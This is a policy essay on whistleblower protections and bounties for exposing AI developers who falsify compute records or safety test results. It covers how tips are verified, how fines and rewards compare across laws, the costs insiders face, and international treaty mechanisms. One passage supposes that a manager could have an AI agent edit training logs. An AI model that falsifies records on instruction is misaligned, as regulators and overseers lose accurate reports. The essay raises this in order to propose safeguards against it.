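Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The GPT-4 figure leaves out staff at Microsoft, which helped with the computing infrastructure. Many of these people could have said roughly how long training took, but to recognise a false record, a person must also know what the company reported. The engineer who reads the hardware log and the lawyer who files the notification to the European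 Commission may never see each other's documents.

The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know that a record is false. Suppose that each of them has a 1% chance of reporting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is then 94% if 287 people know, but only 5% if five do. With five people, a bounty that tripled each person's chance of reporting would raise the overall chance to just 14%. Colleagues share the same fears and loyalties, so the real chance is probably lower in both cases.

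Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially check what their employer has declared about their own work, which would cost little. For example, a regulator could show the chips' reported running time to a few of the engineers who kept them running. This might work better than a larger reward, because it would turn employees who didn't know the company had lied into witnesses.

Outsiders each see only part of the evidence. A cloud provider's staff know how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but may not know which model the customer was training. Chip suppliers know what they delivered. Either group could help expose a hidden cluster of chips, but would not normally see the compute figure. A developer that owns its data centres may have no cloud provider.

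Companies that test models for developers could know about a false safety result. According to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, California's legislators cut protections for these evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, and a developer can silence them with a nondisclosure agreement. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting evaluators, contractors, board members and former employees.

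AI agents already do much of the coding at leading developers, and the number of human witnesses may fall as they take on more. If a manager can tell an agent to edit the log, the engineer who would once have received that instruction won't learn of it. Baker and colleagues expect some people, including executives, data centre crews and staff who oversee the systems, to remain even if AI can do all the engineering. But a crew that maintains the cooling equipment is unlikely to notice a changed number in a spreadsheet.

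A bounty has no obvious effect on an AI agent, but developers could train agents to refuse instructions to falsify records and to report them. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility for international agreements, which could require it. A company could remove the behaviour, but the people who removed it would know that something was wrong. Agents also commonly leave a record of their instructions, which could give a human witness better evidence than a spoken conversation would.

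### Checking the tip

A tip can make a small falsehood much easier to detect. Cutting two days from the record of a 30-day training run hides less than 7% of the month's electricity use, and an inspector might attribute that difference to the weather or idle chips. If an insider names the two days, the inspector can check the meter readings for those days alone. If the 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment draw 14 megawatts during training (an invented figure), the meter would show about that much power use after the company said the run had ended.

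The company could reply that the chips were busy with another job, and the inspector could ask which one. Running 10,000 chips for 30 days amounts to 300,000 chip-days, and the reported run accounts for 280,000. The company would have to explain the other 20,000, and a real job should have left its own logs and results. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that computing power is finite, so a developer that accounts for more of it can hide less.

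A stronger test would be to repeat part of the training on computers that the inspectors trust and see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues describe this method, but in 2025 they considered several of its technical problems unsolved. They also warn that measurements such as power use have a margin of error, so such measurements suit cases where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. A 7% understatement is not tolerable when it moves a model below a legal threshold, which makes the insider's dates more useful.

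Purchase records are better evidence of hidden equipment than of how it was used. An invoice for 12,000 chips contradicts a claim to own 10,000, but it does not show how long the chips ran. A company can forge its copy of the invoice, but the supplier has its own copy.

False safety test results may be harder to confirm. If an insider reports that staff ran a test five times and kept only the best score, the testing software may still have a log of the other four attempts. If someone has deleted the log, officials could rerun the test, but a worse score would not prove that staff had lied about the score they reported. A written instruction to drop the bad results would be much stronger evidence.

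Officials also have to understand what an insider gives them. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI tips have technical experts or ready access to them. They say the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nobody will act, and they want agencies to acknowledge reports and give feedback by fixed deadlines. The EU's Whistleblower Directive allows seven days for acknowledgment and three months for feedback.

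Harack and colleagues favour monitoring AI hardware over relying on people because it can examine computations in detail and on a large scale. They argue that checks based on personnel create a much more severe conflict between openness and security, since a person who explains a violation may also reveal other secrets.

This objection is strongest between rival countries, where the inspectors may work for an adversary. A national regulator can often demand documents from a company already, so a whistleblower who tells it which log to ask for need not reveal much more. The hardware for detailed monitoring is also not ready. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that getting it ready would take a few years of serious effort, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible within a year.

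A whistleblower program can be easy to set up and still receive no useful tips. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such programs are, because a violator could share the secret only with a few loyal, closely watched people.

### A fine large enough to share

If legislators added a reward of 10% to 30% to each of the main AI laws, the most an insider could receive would vary greatly from law to law.

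| | Maximum fine | Reward at 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developer with €20 billion in turnover | €600 million | €60 million to €180 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with €500 million or less in turnover | €15 million | €1.5 million to €4.5 million |
| California, each violation; New York, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| New York, each later violation | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
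| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | None | None |

The European rewards would be among the largest anywhere if the Commission imposed the maximum fine. But if it fined the larger developer €6 million for understating its compute by 7%, the insider would receive between €600,000 and €1.8 million. The fine would be easier to collect from a large developer than from chip smugglers, since the developer has revenue and wants to keep its customers.

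A single violation in California would earn an insider no reward under a rule like the SEC's, which requires sanctions above $1 million. If the attorney general proved two false statements in one case, the penalties could total $2 million and pass the minimum, but the insider would get no more than $600,000.

Raising the percentage, as Beri and Baker suggest, does little when the fine is small. An insider who received half of a $1 million penalty would get $500,000, but the penalty would still be too low to deter a large company. If skipping a safety test let a developer launch a month earlier and earn an extra $200 million, it could pay the $1 million fine every time and still profit. For much the same reason, Ganz and Koch recommend setting fines for retaliation as a share of revenue.

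The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not raise any money for a bounty, because it compensates people who suffer retaliation but does not penalise the company for the original violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, has proposed adding civil penalties. Congress could pay a bounty from those penalties, although Ganz and Koch's guide, which AIWI published, does not recommend one.

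### What an engineer gives up

AI engineers have more to lose than most of the whistleblowers in earlier studies. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares or similar compensation. Existing whistleblower laws do not explicitly cover lost equity, although Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let an employee recover it.

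Suppose an engineer who reports a false record might have to take a job that pays $300,000 less for five years and forfeit $1 million in unvested shares, for a total loss of $2.5 million. If she sees an even chance of this happening, her expected loss is $1.25 million. If the chance of an award is 10% and a five-year wait cuts its value to 60%, then under the reporting inequality from earlier, each dollar of a possible award is worth six cents to her today.

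The largest Californian reward for one violation, $300,000, would then be worth $18,000. Even the entire $1 million fine would be worth only $60,000 to her. The €60 million European reward would be worth about €3.6 million, more than enough to cover her expected loss. At a 20% share, the fine would have to reach about $104 million for the award alone to cover that loss. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, that is about 0.5% of turnover, well below the maximum fine a European regulator could impose.

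The calculation changes for the most sought-after staff because they have more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone with $20 million at stake, a fifth of that amount, and a 50% chance of losing it has an expected loss of $10 million. The European reward would be worth at most €10.8 million to them, and only if both the fine and the reward percentage were the maximum allowed.

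The engineer could also lose money on her shares, even if she stays anonymous. Suppose she owns $5 million of the company's shares, and news of the false record cuts their value by 10%. She loses $500,000, and a law against retaliation does not compensate her. She may be unable to sell beforehand, because shares in private companies are hard to sell, and selling because of undisclosed bad news could break securities law. Her colleagues' shares fall too, which gives them a reason to resent her. Social pressure discouraged at least 47% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample.

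Some AI insiders report without any prospect of a reward. AIWI has documented six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous ones at AI developers and large technology companies. One of them gave US regulators safety reports that contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. Like the interviews with relators in drug cases, these accounts leave out insiders who kept quiet.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that experiments conflict on whether money weakens moral motives, but they judge that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. That seems reasonable for an engineer facing a seven-figure loss but less certain for one who would have reported anyway, so a program should probably let people decline the reward or give it away.

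### Rewards that do not depend on a fine

A fixed reward would avoid the problem of small penalties. The government would announce the amount in advance and pay it once officials confirmed that a record was false, regardless of the fine. It could pay someone who exposed a false test record before the company released the model, when the information would be most useful but there might be no damage to measure.

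*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related proposal to match 50% of the money whistleblowers lose. The engineer who stands to lose $2.5 million would get $1.25 million if she lost it, so her expected loss would fall from $1.25 million to $625,000. This is closer to insurance than to a bounty, since it pays nothing to a whistleblower whose employer doesn't retaliate.

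A fixed reward that is quicker and more certain than a share of a fine can also be much smaller and have the same effect. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will confirm her tip and pay her within a year, and that each year of delay makes the money worth 10% less to her. A reward of about $2.8 million would cover her expected loss. If she had only a 10% chance of receiving a share of a fine, and it took five years, that share would have to be about $21 million.

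A $1 million fine, however, would not cover a $2.8 million reward, so the rest would have to come from taxpayers, donors or a levy on developers. Officials would also need a rule for deciding which falsehoods qualify for the full reward, or they might owe someone millions for exposing a wrong date that affected nothing.

Givati's warning about rewards larger than the sanction applies here too, because a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the $1.8 million difference. A developer with billions in revenue would have no reason to risk its reputation for that amount, but a failing start-up might. Officials could reduce the danger by refusing to pay anyone who helped plan the falsehood, though they would have to detect the collusion first.

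### Trade secrets, classified work and reports from abroad

An engineer with proof of a false compute record probably has trade secrets too, since a training log can reveal how a company builds its models. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given some protection since 2016. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that a person cannot be held civilly or criminally liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

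The San Francisco engineer may fall outside this immunity if she sends the log directly to the European Commission, because the statute does not mention foreign officials. The immunity also does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. She could show the log to her own lawyer, but the lawyer would have to work out what the Commission is allowed to see.

She could often tell officials which two days were missing and where the original file was, without handing over the log herself. Officials could then demand the file from the company. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties to an agreement define in advance what a whistleblower may disclose. They would allow a general description of the violation and enough information to investigate it, but generally not copies of models, data or code. A bounty makes such limits more important, because someone who hopes for a large award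 has a reason to copy more than she needs.

She has fewer choices still if her work is classified. The trade secret immunity does not permit anyone to give classified information to an official who lacks clearance, so a program that covered military or intelligence models would need cleared staff and secure ways to receive tips. A fifth of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample came from intelligence, more than from any other field. Two people in the sample leaked anonymously, Chelsea Manning to WikiLeaks and Reality Winner to The Intercept, and both lost their anonymity.

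Immigration status can deter workers in the United States from reporting. Many technology workers there are not citizens, and Ganz and Koch note that an engineer who loses her job for reporting may also lose her visa, which would make it hard to pursue a claim. They recommend letting her stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct she disclosed took place. For whistleblowers in other countries, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States grants to some informants.

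The danger is greater when a government is behind the false record. It could watch an engineer's home, read her messages and arrest her for contacting a foreign inspector. A large reward would be of little use to her if she could not leave the country. Baker and colleagues propose that governments agree to send all the relevant staff on regular visits of equal length to an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes guarantees of asylum.

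*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who evade limits by spreading a training run over many sites. It rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups that do this, because distributed training takes more people than training in one place. It rates their effectiveness against governments as low. It recommends extending the SEC's model to unauthorised training runs, as a companion to the chip-smuggling bill that the Senate passed.

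Rewarding whistleblowers with a percentage of the fine makes little sense when the violator is a government, because a government that cheats on an agreement is unlikely to pay a fine. The other parties to the agreement would have to fund the reward. In the early 1960s, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed rewarding citizens who reported their own country's secret violations of a disarmament agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, applies a similar idea to AI. It would offer protection, incentives and assistance to people who report hidden chips, undeclared data centres or falsified declarations, and would allow inspections of suspected sites based on credible information.
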